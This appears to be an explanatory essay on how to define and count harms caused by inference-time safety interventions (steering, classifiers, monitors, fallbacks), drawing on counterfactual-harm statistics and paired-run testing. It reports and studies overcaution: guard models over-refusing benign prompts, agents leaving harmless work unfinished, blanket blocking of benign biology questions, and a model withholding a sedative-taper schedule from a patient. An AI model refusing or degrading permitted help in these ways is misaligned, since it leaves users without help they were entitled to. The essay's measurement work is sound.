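# Defining and measuring harms caused by safety interventions on language models

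## What inference-time safety interventions do and how they can cause harm

An inference-time safety intervention is a change to a language model's input, internal activity, word choice or output, made while the model is in use and without retraining it. Retraining, the main alternative, is costly (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *CARE*), and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, can still work on a retrained model. Developers use inference-time interventions to make answers safer, but sometimes an intervention makes an answer worse than the one the model would have given without it.

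### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

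The same prompt can give different answers because of sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 should prevent this, but in practice it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of requests a server handles together. Such a small difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ too.

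A model's safety decisions can vary noticeably between runs of the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draw). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different decisions across the 20 runs, with a refusal in one and partial or full compliance in another. Even at temperature 0, decisions differed between seeds on 5% to 12% of prompts, though some of those differences came from the model that labelled the answers. The tested models were small, and the rates may not apply to the largest ones. Still, anyone who runs a prompt once with an intervention and once without should expect some noise flips, which are differences caused by the random draw rather than the intervention.

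### The families of intervention

The simplest intervention is a safety instruction in the prompt. Chat products usually place a system prompt, written by the developer, ahead of the user's message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes instructions not to write malicious code, even for teaching, and not to give precise diet numbers to a user who shows signs of disordered eating. Developers can also use the system prompt to correct problems in a model's behavior. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported some regressions in how the model handled talk of suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the system prompt had largely dealt with them.

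Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers compare activations on examples that show a trait with those on examples that lack it, and take the difference as a direction. They then push the activations along that direction during generation. Activation capping is a lighter version that changes the activations only when their value along a direction drops below a floor, and then raises the value back to that floor. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies capping to a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from other characters it can play. Anthropic reports that capping cut harmful responses by roughly half on the open models tested, with no loss on capability benchmarks.

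Decoding-time methods change how the next token is chosen. Contrastive decoding runs a second model alongside the main one and subtracts the second model's token scores, multiplied by a strength α, from the main model's. Hu and colleagues used a second model without safety training and gave it an unsafe system prompt, so that the tokens it favoured became less likely.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that sort requests or answers into allowed and not allowed. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged biology question goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, while an attempt to extract a Fable model's hidden reasoning gets no answer. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is called a fallback. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the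 latest message, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

A monitor checks the answer while the model is writing it and can stop or correct it. Hu and colleagues' system holds the most recent tokens in a buffer, hidden from the user, while a guard model checks them. If the guard model flags the text, the system deletes the buffer, returns the main model to the point before the deleted text and has it rewrite the passage. Monitors can also check actions. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes one for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks by running commands.

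These families overlap. For example, the monitor of Hu and colleagues can use contrastive decoding for the rewrite. The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) doesn't fit any of the descriptions above very well. It adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model but leaves the visible words unchanged. For the study of harm, the family probably matters less than whether the intervention acts on every request or only on some, because one that acts on every request could make every answer worse.

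### How an answer can get worse

The most troubling outcome is an answer that becomes unsafe because of the safety measure. Saglam and Kalogerias put 400 plainly harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and a moderation tool flagged the answers to 17 of them. The count rose to 22 with AdaSteer, a steering method, and to 25 with RESTA, which adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt. The differences are small and come without error bars. They are also net counts, so a rise of five could mean five newly unsafe answers, or fifteen newly unsafe answers and ten that the intervention made safe. Both methods did help on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts of the kind that jailbreakers write. AdaSteer reduced the number of prompts with flagged answers from 218 to 85, and RESTA reduced it to 199.

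An intervention can also make a safe answer wrong. Traits inside a model are not fully separate, so changing one may change others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, and checked each for damage to knowledge, mathematics and fluency, among other things. Damage generally grew with the strength of the intervention. No activation steering method beat a well-made prompt at producing the intended behaviour without also doing more damage elsewhere. The study targeted many kinds of concepts, not safety behaviours in particular, so it suggests a risk of the technique more than it measures the harm from any safety product.

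Interventions can also garble text. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at full strength to every request, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score for responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero. Garbled text rarely contains usable instructions for a crime, so a method that degrades text can appear to make it safer. *TRACE* (2026), which describes another steering method, acknowledges that degraded writing may explain part of its drop in successful attacks. When Hu and colleagues' monitor switched contrastive decoding on only after a warning, the harmful share was even lower, at 4.57%, and overall quality held up far better.

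Over-refusal, or declining a harmless request, is the side effect users are most likely to notice. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), the existing guard model that best suppressed harm had an over-refusal rate of 55.48%. A more selective monitor's rate was 11.64%, less than three points above the unprotected model's. The equivalent for an agent is leaving harmless work unfinished. Reviewers of 300 AgentGuard runs found 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. In 25 of the 32, the agent left harmless work unfinished. In six, the guardrail led to abnormal behaviour that did not occur without it, and one run had both problems.

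The user may also get an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic openly chose this approach for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but still trigger the classifier. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The harm from a fallback depends on the question. Someone who wants a lab result explained may lose nothing, since Opus 5 is a capable model, while a drug researcher may lose the ability they came for. At launch, Anthropic said that one or more of Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken triggers.

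### Iatrogenic harm

Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by medical treatment, such as a drug's side effects or an infection from surgery. Several 2026 papers apply the term to AI, in different senses.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studies what models leave out. A model with strong safety training gave a psychiatrist a schedule for taking a patient off alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. It withheld the schedule from a patient who described the same situation, with ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. That harm probably comes from training rather than an inference-time intervention. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) also deals with training. It uses "iatrogenic" for a pattern in which harm rises with the strength of an intervention and is absent without it, but does not claim to have isolated the cause.

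Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) comes closer to inference-time interventions. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many had safety instructions in their prompts. Groups with more instructed agents scored lower on Fukui's index of dysfunction in English but higher in Japanese. The English benefit held across three model families, but the Japanese reversal did not. The study also measured how simulated groups behaved, which is quite different from measuring whether one user's answer got worse.

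Fukui borrows a distinction from the social critic Ivan Illich, who separated clinical iatrogenesis, where a particular treatment injures a particular patient, from the broader damage that medical institutions do to society. The clinical sense is the one that suits a steering method or a classifier. It also requires stronger evidence, because someone has to show that the patient would have been better off untreated.

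### The vocabulary of a test

To show that an intervention caused harm, a tester compares answers with and without the intervention. Each condition is called an arm, as in a drug trial. The arm used as the standard is the comparator, usually the same model without the intervention.

A harmful prompt asks for something the model shouldn't provide, and a benign prompt asks for something harmless, even if it looks alarming. Saglam and Kalogerias distinguish a prompt's intent from its wording. For example, a prompt worded like a jailbreak may be innocent creative writing, and a polite, direct question may be a request for a weapon. A test needs both harmful and benign prompts, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone.

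A judge must then decide whether each answer is good or bad. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or, very often, another language model, since there can be a great many answers (Larsen had 70,080). The result depends heavily on the judge's criteria. For example, the moderation tool that Saglam and Kalogerias used scores the content of a text, not whether the model complied, so a refusal that repeats the harmful request can get a high score for harm.

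A rate measured on a limited set of prompts is an estimate, and a confidence interval indicates how far off it could be by chance. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh prompts of the same kind and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that decisions changed on 27.3% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 24.4% to 30.3%. More prompts would have made the interval narrower.

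The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. With a different judge model, Larsen's figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 32%, which lies outside that interval. More prompts would not have removed this difference, because it came from the judges.

### An invented case

Suppose a company adds a steering method to its chatbot. It runs 200 prompts with and without the method and has a judge model compare the answers. It counts a harm event whenever the steered answer is worse than the unsteered one by a rule fixed beforehand. It finds none and announces that the method does no harm.

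The number of steered answers judged worse could depend on whether they were compared with the bare model or with last month's product, which had its own system prompt and classifiers. It could also depend on the judge. A judge model that checks only for dangerous content would miss a wrong drug dose, a garbled paragraph or a needless refusal. If all 200 prompts were harmful, the test could not have revealed needless refusals. Even if the method spoiled one answer in every hundred, a test of 200 independent prompts would find no spoiled answers about 13% of the time.

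## Decide what counts as a harm event

A tester who counts the answers that an intervention made worse needs a rule for what counts as worse. Statisticians have argued for several years about how to write such a rule, mostly for medical treatments, and their disagreement is relevant to the design of a safety test.

### Harm as a loss against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, began with a definition from philosophy: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. This is a counterfactual definition, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They turned it into a formula. If an agent takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

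$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *U* is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The default action, *ā*, is whatever the agent would otherwise have done, and *y\** is an outcome that the default might have produced. For each *y\**, the formula calculates the utility lost by not following the default and replaces any negative loss with zero. It then averages these losses, weighting each by the probability of its *y\**. Benefit is the same average with the subtraction reversed. For a chatbot, *x* could be the prompt, *a* answering with a safeguard on, and *ā* answering with it off.

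Richens and colleagues proved that the two quantities add up neatly:

$$E[U\mid a]-E[U\mid \bar a]=E[\text{benefit}]-E[\text{harm}]$$

The average change in utility is therefore a net figure, and a large benefit can hide a good deal of harm.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of everyone who receives it, would have recovered untreated.

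| | Recover | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | | | |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, even though comparing recovery rates gives no reason to prefer it. Similarly, a safeguard that leaves a chatbot's average score unchanged may have made some answers worse and others better.

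### The interventionist view

The 10% in the table is correct only if the allergy is equally common among patients who would recover untreated and those who would not. If it occurred only among patients who were going to die anyway, treatment 2 would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, and a trial would still show recovery rates of 50% and 80%. A trial cannot directly distinguish these cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated.

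Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out an alternative that needs no such assumption. A treatment does interventionist harm if it lowers the expected utility of patients who share the relevant features *l*, meaning the known features that a doctor can use to choose between treatments:

$$E[U^{\text{treated}}\mid L=l]<E[U^{\text{untreated}}\mid L=l]$$

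A randomized trial can estimate both sides. By this definition, treatment 2 harms no one as long as doctors can't identify the allergic patients. If an allergy test could identify them, the treatment would harm them, because their chance of survival would fall from 50% to zero.

Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither definition, but most of their objections are to the counterfactual one. A policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will sometimes reject the treatment with the fewest deaths. Nobody can audit such a policy by direct observation, because nobody can tell which patients the treatment killed and which would have died anyway. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

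The objection most relevant to language models comes from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*. Someone must play with either their current gun, which kills with probability 1/6, or an alternative, which kills with probability 1/7. The player should switch. But suppose that, under a "first, do no harm" rule, a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a death prevented. If the two spins are independent, the chance that the player would survive the old gun but not the new one is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. The chance of the reverse is 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42. The value of switching under the rule is therefore 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

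Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails for the 1/6 of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails for the 1/7 with a different condition. The arithmetic is identical, but here 5/42 of the population have a fixed trait that makes the switch fatal, so reluctance to switch is easier to defend. When chance operates within each case, as with the gun, they recommend averaging over chance before comparing the options. Switching then has a positive value of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

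A language model's sampled answers vary by chance, so a tester can record harm events even when an intervention makes bad answers less likely. Suppose a model answers each prompt in a set badly in one run out of six without the intervention and one out of seven with it. A tester who ran each prompt once under each condition would see a good answer turn bad (a harm event) on about 12% of the prompts and a bad answer turn good (a repair) on about 14%. Those harm events would be noise flips. If the intervention spoils the answer to a prompt nearly every time, the harm can more plausibly be attributed to the intervention.

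*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025), a reply to the definition of the same name, identifies a different problem, which arises when there are more than two options. It describes three hypothetical ways of managing tuberculosis and ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1); 5/6 keep a latent infection (rank 4) |
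| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (rank 2); 1/2 are cured with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a lesser drug resistance (rank 3); 1/6 are cured without side effects (rank 6) |

Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of the patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that switched treatments whenever at least as many patients gained as lost would end up with the weak antibiotics. The comparisons form a circle because counting patients leaves out how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea.

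Ranking treatments by average utility can't produce a cycle, because each treatment gets a single number. But someone has to choose the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud gave two sets, both of which respect the ranking from 1 to 6. Under one set, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last, while the other set reverses the order.

### What the defenders answer

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, argue that averages can hide a harmful treatment. In their example, a drug cuts deaths among men by 28 percentage points. By combining trial data with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it, they calculated that the drug would kill 21% of all men, who would have lived without it. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) found the same harm by splitting the men into two groups.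 The drug raised deaths by 70 points among men who would not have chosen it and lowered them by 70 points among those who would. Neither approach could detect the harm from the overall average alone, but Sarvet and Stensrud proved that, given both kinds of data, the two always agree on whether there is any harm to detect.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) answers the charge of incoherence by showing that preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the ban on circular preferences, if they cover both what happened and what would have happened under each alternative. On this account, the three tuberculosis comparisons are three separate decisions. Someone who chooses among all three treatments at once, with one utility function for all of them, gets a consistent ranking. The drawback is that the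 order of two treatments can then depend on which other treatments are available.

They also apply the roulette numbers to cash bail, supposing that it prevents a new arrest for 6/42 of defendants and causes one for 5/42. A judge who puts more weight on harm done by the state may reasonably decide against bail, even though bail lowers the overall arrest rate. They also point out that "average first" is an incomplete instruction, because two formulas can agree whenever the outcomes are certain and disagree when they are uncertain. In the roulette case, one such formula favours the safer gun and another gives −1/21 again.

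Koch and colleagues make a good case that the counterfactual definition is coherent. Their case is less help to a company that tests each new safeguard only against the last one, because a series of apparent improvements can lead it back to a safeguard it already replaced. Unlike a doctor, a tester of language models can send the same prompt to both arms as many times as needed and estimate how often each arm answers it badly. If the prompt is the relevant feature *l*, the tester can use the interventionist definition to identify harm prompt by prompt, and much of the dispute disappears. If each arm gets different prompts, the tester can only put bounds on the share harmed. The defenders are right that a test should count the prompts that get worse separately, without letting improvements on other prompts cancel them out, but it should take more than one unlucky draw to count a prompt as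 worse, as the critics argue.

### The comparator

Richens and colleagues measure harm relative to a default action, which the person asking must choose. They imagine a patient who dies untreated. If a passing bystander failed to help, the natural default is no treatment, and the bystander did no harm. If a doctor failed to give a treatment that guidelines required, the natural default is that treatment, and the expected harm is above zero. The default can itself be harmful. Any action does zero harm compared with itself, so comparing a new safeguard with an old one can't reveal damage that both do equally.

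Suppose a carer tells a chatbot that her father has taken his blood-pressure tablet twice this morning. She asks which symptoms to watch for and what to do about tomorrow's dose. The tester gives an answer 0 for dangerous advice, 1 for a refusal, 2 for sound but incomplete advice and 3 for a complete and correct answer. With the new steering method, the chatbot scores 2 because it lists the warning signs and tells her to phone a pharmacist, but doesn't mention tomorrow's dose.

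| Comparator | Its answer | Score | The steered answer (score 2) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no intervention | Covers the symptoms and tomorrow's dose | 3 | a harm event |
| Previous safeguard | Lists the symptoms only | 2 | neither |
| Outright refusal | Declines to give medical advice | 1 | a benefit |

Comparing a safeguard with the unguarded model shows how much worse off the safeguard leaves the user. Comparing it with the previous safeguard shows whether the update is an improvement, which is probably what the company most wants to know. Refusal is a reasonable comparator only where the company would otherwise block the topic, as Anthropic did with almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It is a very lenient comparator, because on this scale only dangerous advice scores below a refusal. Anyone who claims that a safeguard "does no harm" should therefore name the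 comparator, and if they name only one, the unguarded model is usually the most informative. A company that also compares each release with the last should keep the unguarded model as a fixed reference, so that it notices if a series of apparent improvements has left users worse off overall.

The tester must also decide which other safeguards to leave running. Richens and colleagues discuss a puzzle in which Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice, yet most people would say that she harmed him. To resolve this, they calculate both the total harm and the direct harm, where the direct harm excludes Alice's effect on Eve. The same puzzle can arise in a chatbot with several layers of protection. Steering might turn a good answer into a refusal when a classifier would have blocked the answer anyway. The test would then find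 no harm from steering if the classifier was running in both arms, but would find harm if it was off in both. The first result describes what users experience, and the second is more useful to an engineer considering removing the classifier.

### The scale and the size of the drop

The simplest scale has two values, right and wrong. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) used it in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* to study software that helps people classify things by narrowing down the possible labels. The software causes harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong when using it. If a chatbot test is scored this way, a prompt that the unguarded model already fails can't produce a harm event, however bad the guarded answer is.

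With only two outcomes, and with harm and benefit weighted equally, the tuberculosis circle can't occur. But a right-or-wrong scale misses a fall from an excellent answer to a barely acceptable one. A finer scale catches that fall but also picks up many trivial changes, so the tester needs to set a minimum drop that counts as a harm event. In the carer's case, with a minimum of two points, the first row of the table would no longer contain a harm event. A minimum drop can also miss damage that builds up over several releases. If four successive releases each lower a score by half a point and the minimum is one point, no release causes a harm event when compared with the one before, even though the score falls by two points in total.

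The number of losses and their size are separate quantities. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the proportion of individuals who do worse under one action than under another, and the harm value as the expected loss. It notes that when an action's effects vary a lot between individuals, the harm rate can be large even if the action is better on average. A safeguard that adds a clumsy sentence to 5% of answers has a high harm rate but a low harm value. Getting a drug dose wrong in one answer out of ten thousand could kill someone, even though the harm rate is tiny.

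Harm can also be defined with an absolute floor. Richens and colleagues discuss a rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in which an action counts as harm only if it leaves the person below a set level of utility. They object that this definition would not count a thief as harming someone by taking half of their lottery winnings, because the victim is still rich. A floor is still a useful addition to a safety test because it separates answers that got worse from answers that became unacceptable.

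### Severity grades

Severity grades let a wrong medication dose count for more than a clumsy sentence. The grades below are one possible scheme for a general chatbot.

| Grade | What is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time or polish | A repeated sentence or an unnecessary warning |
| 2 | The help requested, with little at stake | A refusal to edit a crime story |
| 3 | Correct help that health, money or legal rights depend on | A wrong dose or a missing emergency instruction |
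| 4 | Protection from grave injury to the user or others | Weapon instructions that the comparator withheld |

The grade should describe the change from the comparator's answer, not only the final text. Two identically worded refusals can belong in different grades because a novelist who can't get a scene edited loses an afternoon of work, while the patient in Gringras's study who was running out of alprazolam could be harmed far more seriously.

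Reporting the number of harm events at each grade is safer than combining them into one score. A combined score requires a utility for each grade, and in the tuberculosis example, changing the utilities reversed the whole ranking. Someone will eventually have to weigh the grades against each other and against the benefits, but readers with different priorities can do so only if they have the separate counts.

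### Whether a justified refusal counts as worse

In the formula of Richens and colleagues, *U* stands for the user's preferences. Taken literally, this means that a safeguard harms a user by refusing to help with a poisoning. Few testers would accept that, so they have to state in the rule whose losses count. For a harmful prompt, the people at risk are usually third parties, and a refusal is among the best outcomes. A change from refusal to compliance is therefore a harm event, and the reverse is a repair. For a benign prompt, a refusal ranks below a helpful answer but often above a wrong one, as on the carer's scale.

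This makes the result depend on how the tester labels the prompts. The labels should be final before the run, and the people who assign them shouldn't see the model's answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to label a prompt somewhat suspicious because the model refused it.

Some requests are hard to label because most people who make them mean no harm but a few are dangerous. Many of the biology questions in Anthropic's "safety margin" are like this, and the company may well be right to block them despite the harm to legitimate users. But if a tester counts every refusal that follows company policy as justified, none of those refusals will be recorded as a harm event, however many students and researchers are turned away. It is better to record a refusal of a harmless request as a harm event and note that the policy called for it. If the user gets a fallback answer, the tester can score it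 on the same scale as any other answer.

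## Count harm events with paired runs

Once a tester has a rule for what counts as worse, they run the same prompts with and without the intervention and compare the two answers to each prompt. Counting the worse answers is simple, but working out how many of them the intervention caused is harder, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

### The four-cell table

If the rule sorts answers into good and bad, each pair of answers belongs in one of four cells. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives these counts:

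| | Good with the intervention | Bad with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Good without it | 850 | 50 (harm events) |
| Bad without it | 80 (repairs) | 20 |

The number of good answers rises from 900 to 930. The gain of 30 is the 80 repairs minus the 50 harm events, and the average alone doesn't reveal either number.

Studies of compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run, show that an average can hide many changed answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls answers that change between right and wrong "flips", and found flip rates of 5% or more where overall accuracy had moved by 2% or less. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, but in half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a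 test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so about a third of the answers changed. An exact tie is easier to get by chance in a test that small.

The balance between repairs and harm events depends on how often the model was going to fail anyway. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a critic, a small model that monitors an AI agent and interrupts it when failure looks likely. Suppose the agent fails on a share *f* of tasks without the critic, and the critic repairs a share *r* of those failures and spoils a share *d* of the successes. Then

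$$\text{change in success rate}=f\,r-(1-f)\,d$$

and the critic helps only if *f* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed on about 89%, with *r* around 12% and *d* around 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore about 82%, and the critic came out slightly ahead, repairing about 11% of all tasks and spoiling about 6%.

On question answering, where the agents usually succeeded, the same critic never helped and sometimes did a lot of damage, cutting one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. The critic was good at predicting failure. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. But nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, on tasks that the agent would have got right immediately if left alone.

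### What separate arms can reveal

A company can't always fill in the four cells. In an ordinary product experiment each user gets only one version, so the company learns the success rate in each arm but never sees a pair. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out what those two rates reveal. If *p*₀ is the success rate without the intervention and *p*₁ the rate with it, then

$$\max(0,\;p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\text{share harmed}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\;1-p_1)$$

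If 90% of cases succeed without the intervention and 88% succeed with it, the intervention harms between 2% and 12% of cases. At least 2% must go from good to bad for the success rate to fall by two points. The harmed share can't exceed 12% because every harmed case is bad with the intervention, and only 12% of cases are. The intervention repairs no cases at the lower limit and 10% of cases at the upper limit. Kallus proved that every harmed share between these limits fits the data equally well, so even data from an unlimited number of users wouldn't narrow the range. If half of the cases succeed in each arm, the harmed share could be anything from zero to 50%.

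Splitting the cases into groups can narrow the limits on how many prompts got worse. Suppose medical prompts make up half of the traffic, and their success rate falls from 98% to 82% while the rate for all other prompts rises from 82% to 94%. The overall rates are still 90% and 88%, but at least 16% of the medical prompts, or 8% of all prompts, must have got worse. The upper limit stays at 12% in this example. It falls when the split separates prompts that the model nearly always answered well from those it nearly always answered badly, because the intervention can't spoil an answer that was already bad.

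### Noise flips

Someone testing a language model can run both arms on every prompt and fill in all four cells, but some of the harm events will be noise flips. Suppose a model answers a prompt well 90% of the time and the intervention leaves that probability unchanged. A tester who runs each arm once will get a good answer without the intervention and a bad one with it 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and the reverse equally often. On 1,000 such prompts, noise alone would produce about 90 harm events and 90 repairs.

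Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured the noise that remains at temperature 0. They ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, with the same command and hardware. The score changed on 1.31% of the questions (more than 300). In theory, changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor should not affect the answers, but when they made such changes, the score changed on 2.4% to 2.8% of the questions.

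Noise flips can also inflate rates like the 56% in the critic's pilot. The agent succeeded on only about one task in nine. If luck played much part in those successes, the agent would also have failed many of those tasks in a second run without the critic.

Researchers disagree about what flips mean when average accuracy holds steady. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 8.71% of the questions with almost no change in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues see no accuracy concern there and argue that a fixed limit on flips would raise a false alarm. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse in longer conversations, even when their benchmark accuracy had held steady. For a test of harm, the comparison with the noise level probably matters most. The 8.71% flip rate is several times that of the unmodified model, so compression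 must have caused most of the flips, and about half of them were changes for the worse. At temperature 0, a user who asked one of those questions again would probably keep getting the worse answer.

### Separating harm from noise

The easiest precaution is to run the comparator twice and count how often its own answers go from good to bad. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression, uses a similar control. It reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to see how many decisions change without compression. If two runs of the bare model produce good-to-bad pairs on 9% of prompts, and the bare model and the steered model produce them on 11%, the excess is two percentage points.

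That excess is easy to misread, because it is partly a net figure. For a prompt with success probability *p*₀ without the intervention and *p*₁ with it, the expected rate of good-to-bad pairs is *p*₀(1 − *p*₁). Between two runs of the comparator it is *p*₀(1 − *p*₀). The difference is

$$p_0(1-p_1)-p_0(1-p_0)=p_0(p_0-p_1)$$

which is negative for any prompt that the intervention improved. If half of the prompts fall from 90% to 80% and the other half rise from 90% to 100%, the average excess is zero, even though half of the prompts got worse. An excess well beyond chance is therefore good evidence of harm, provided that both arms ran under the same conditions, but the absence of an excess is weak evidence of safety.

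Repeating each prompt many times in both arms avoids the cancellation. The tester estimates *p*₀ and *p*₁ for each prompt separately and adds up the drops without subtracting the rises. This treats every prompt as its own group in Kallus's formula, so the average drop is the lower limit on the share harmed. This average is also the interventionist harm, measured prompt by prompt. The method assumes that the runs of a prompt are independent and that conditions don't change between the arms.

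Repetition makes ordinary comparisons more sensitive too. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separated prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions tested. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs don't reduce data noise, so they can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts.

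The drawback is that each prompt needs many runs. With 20 runs in each arm, a drop from 90% to 70% on a single prompt is only about 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), and a tester would often miss it. With 50 runs it is about 2.6 times. Adding up the drops also overstates harm, because chance falls go into the total and chance rises don't. If a prompt succeeds 90% of the time in both arms and the tester runs it ten times in each, the average apparent drop is about 5 points, counting rises as zero. A sensible remedy is to use one batch of runs to find the prompts that seem to have got worse and a fresh batch to measure by how much.

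The third option is to save the random numbers used to sample text in one arm and reuse them in the other. One common sampling method draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects every token with exactly its intended probability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes reusing these numbers for a single model and explains the property that makes this useful, called counterfactual stability. A token picked in the first arm is picked again in the second unless its probability has fallen relative to some other token's. If the intervention changes no probabilities, both arms produce the same text and there are no noise flips.

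Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied the idea to comparisons between models and found that sharing random numbers let them reach the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples on several benchmarks. The method needs models with the same vocabulary and a sampler with the stability property. Their proofs cover only single-token answers and, when there are more than two possible tokens, also require the models to be sufficiently similar. A lightly steered model and its unsteered original are therefore good candidates, but the method can't be used for a fallback to a model with a different vocabulary. Longer answers are harder because once the two texts diverge, the shared numbers apply to different sentences and the method may lose much of its benefit. Wang calls fixing the random seed "brittle" for a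 similar reason.

Sharing random numbers doesn't affect either arm's success rate, so it doesn't affect the average change either. It affects only which answers are paired, and the number of harm events depends on that pairing. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a related effect when they ranked models by comparing answers side by side. Shared and independent sampling could give different rankings even with unlimited data. A harm count from a test with shared random numbers therefore can't be compared with one from independent runs, and whoever publishes a count should state which method they used. For most testers, a second comparator run is a reasonable minimum. Repeated runs are worthwhile on prompts where a bad answer would be serious.

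### McNemar's test

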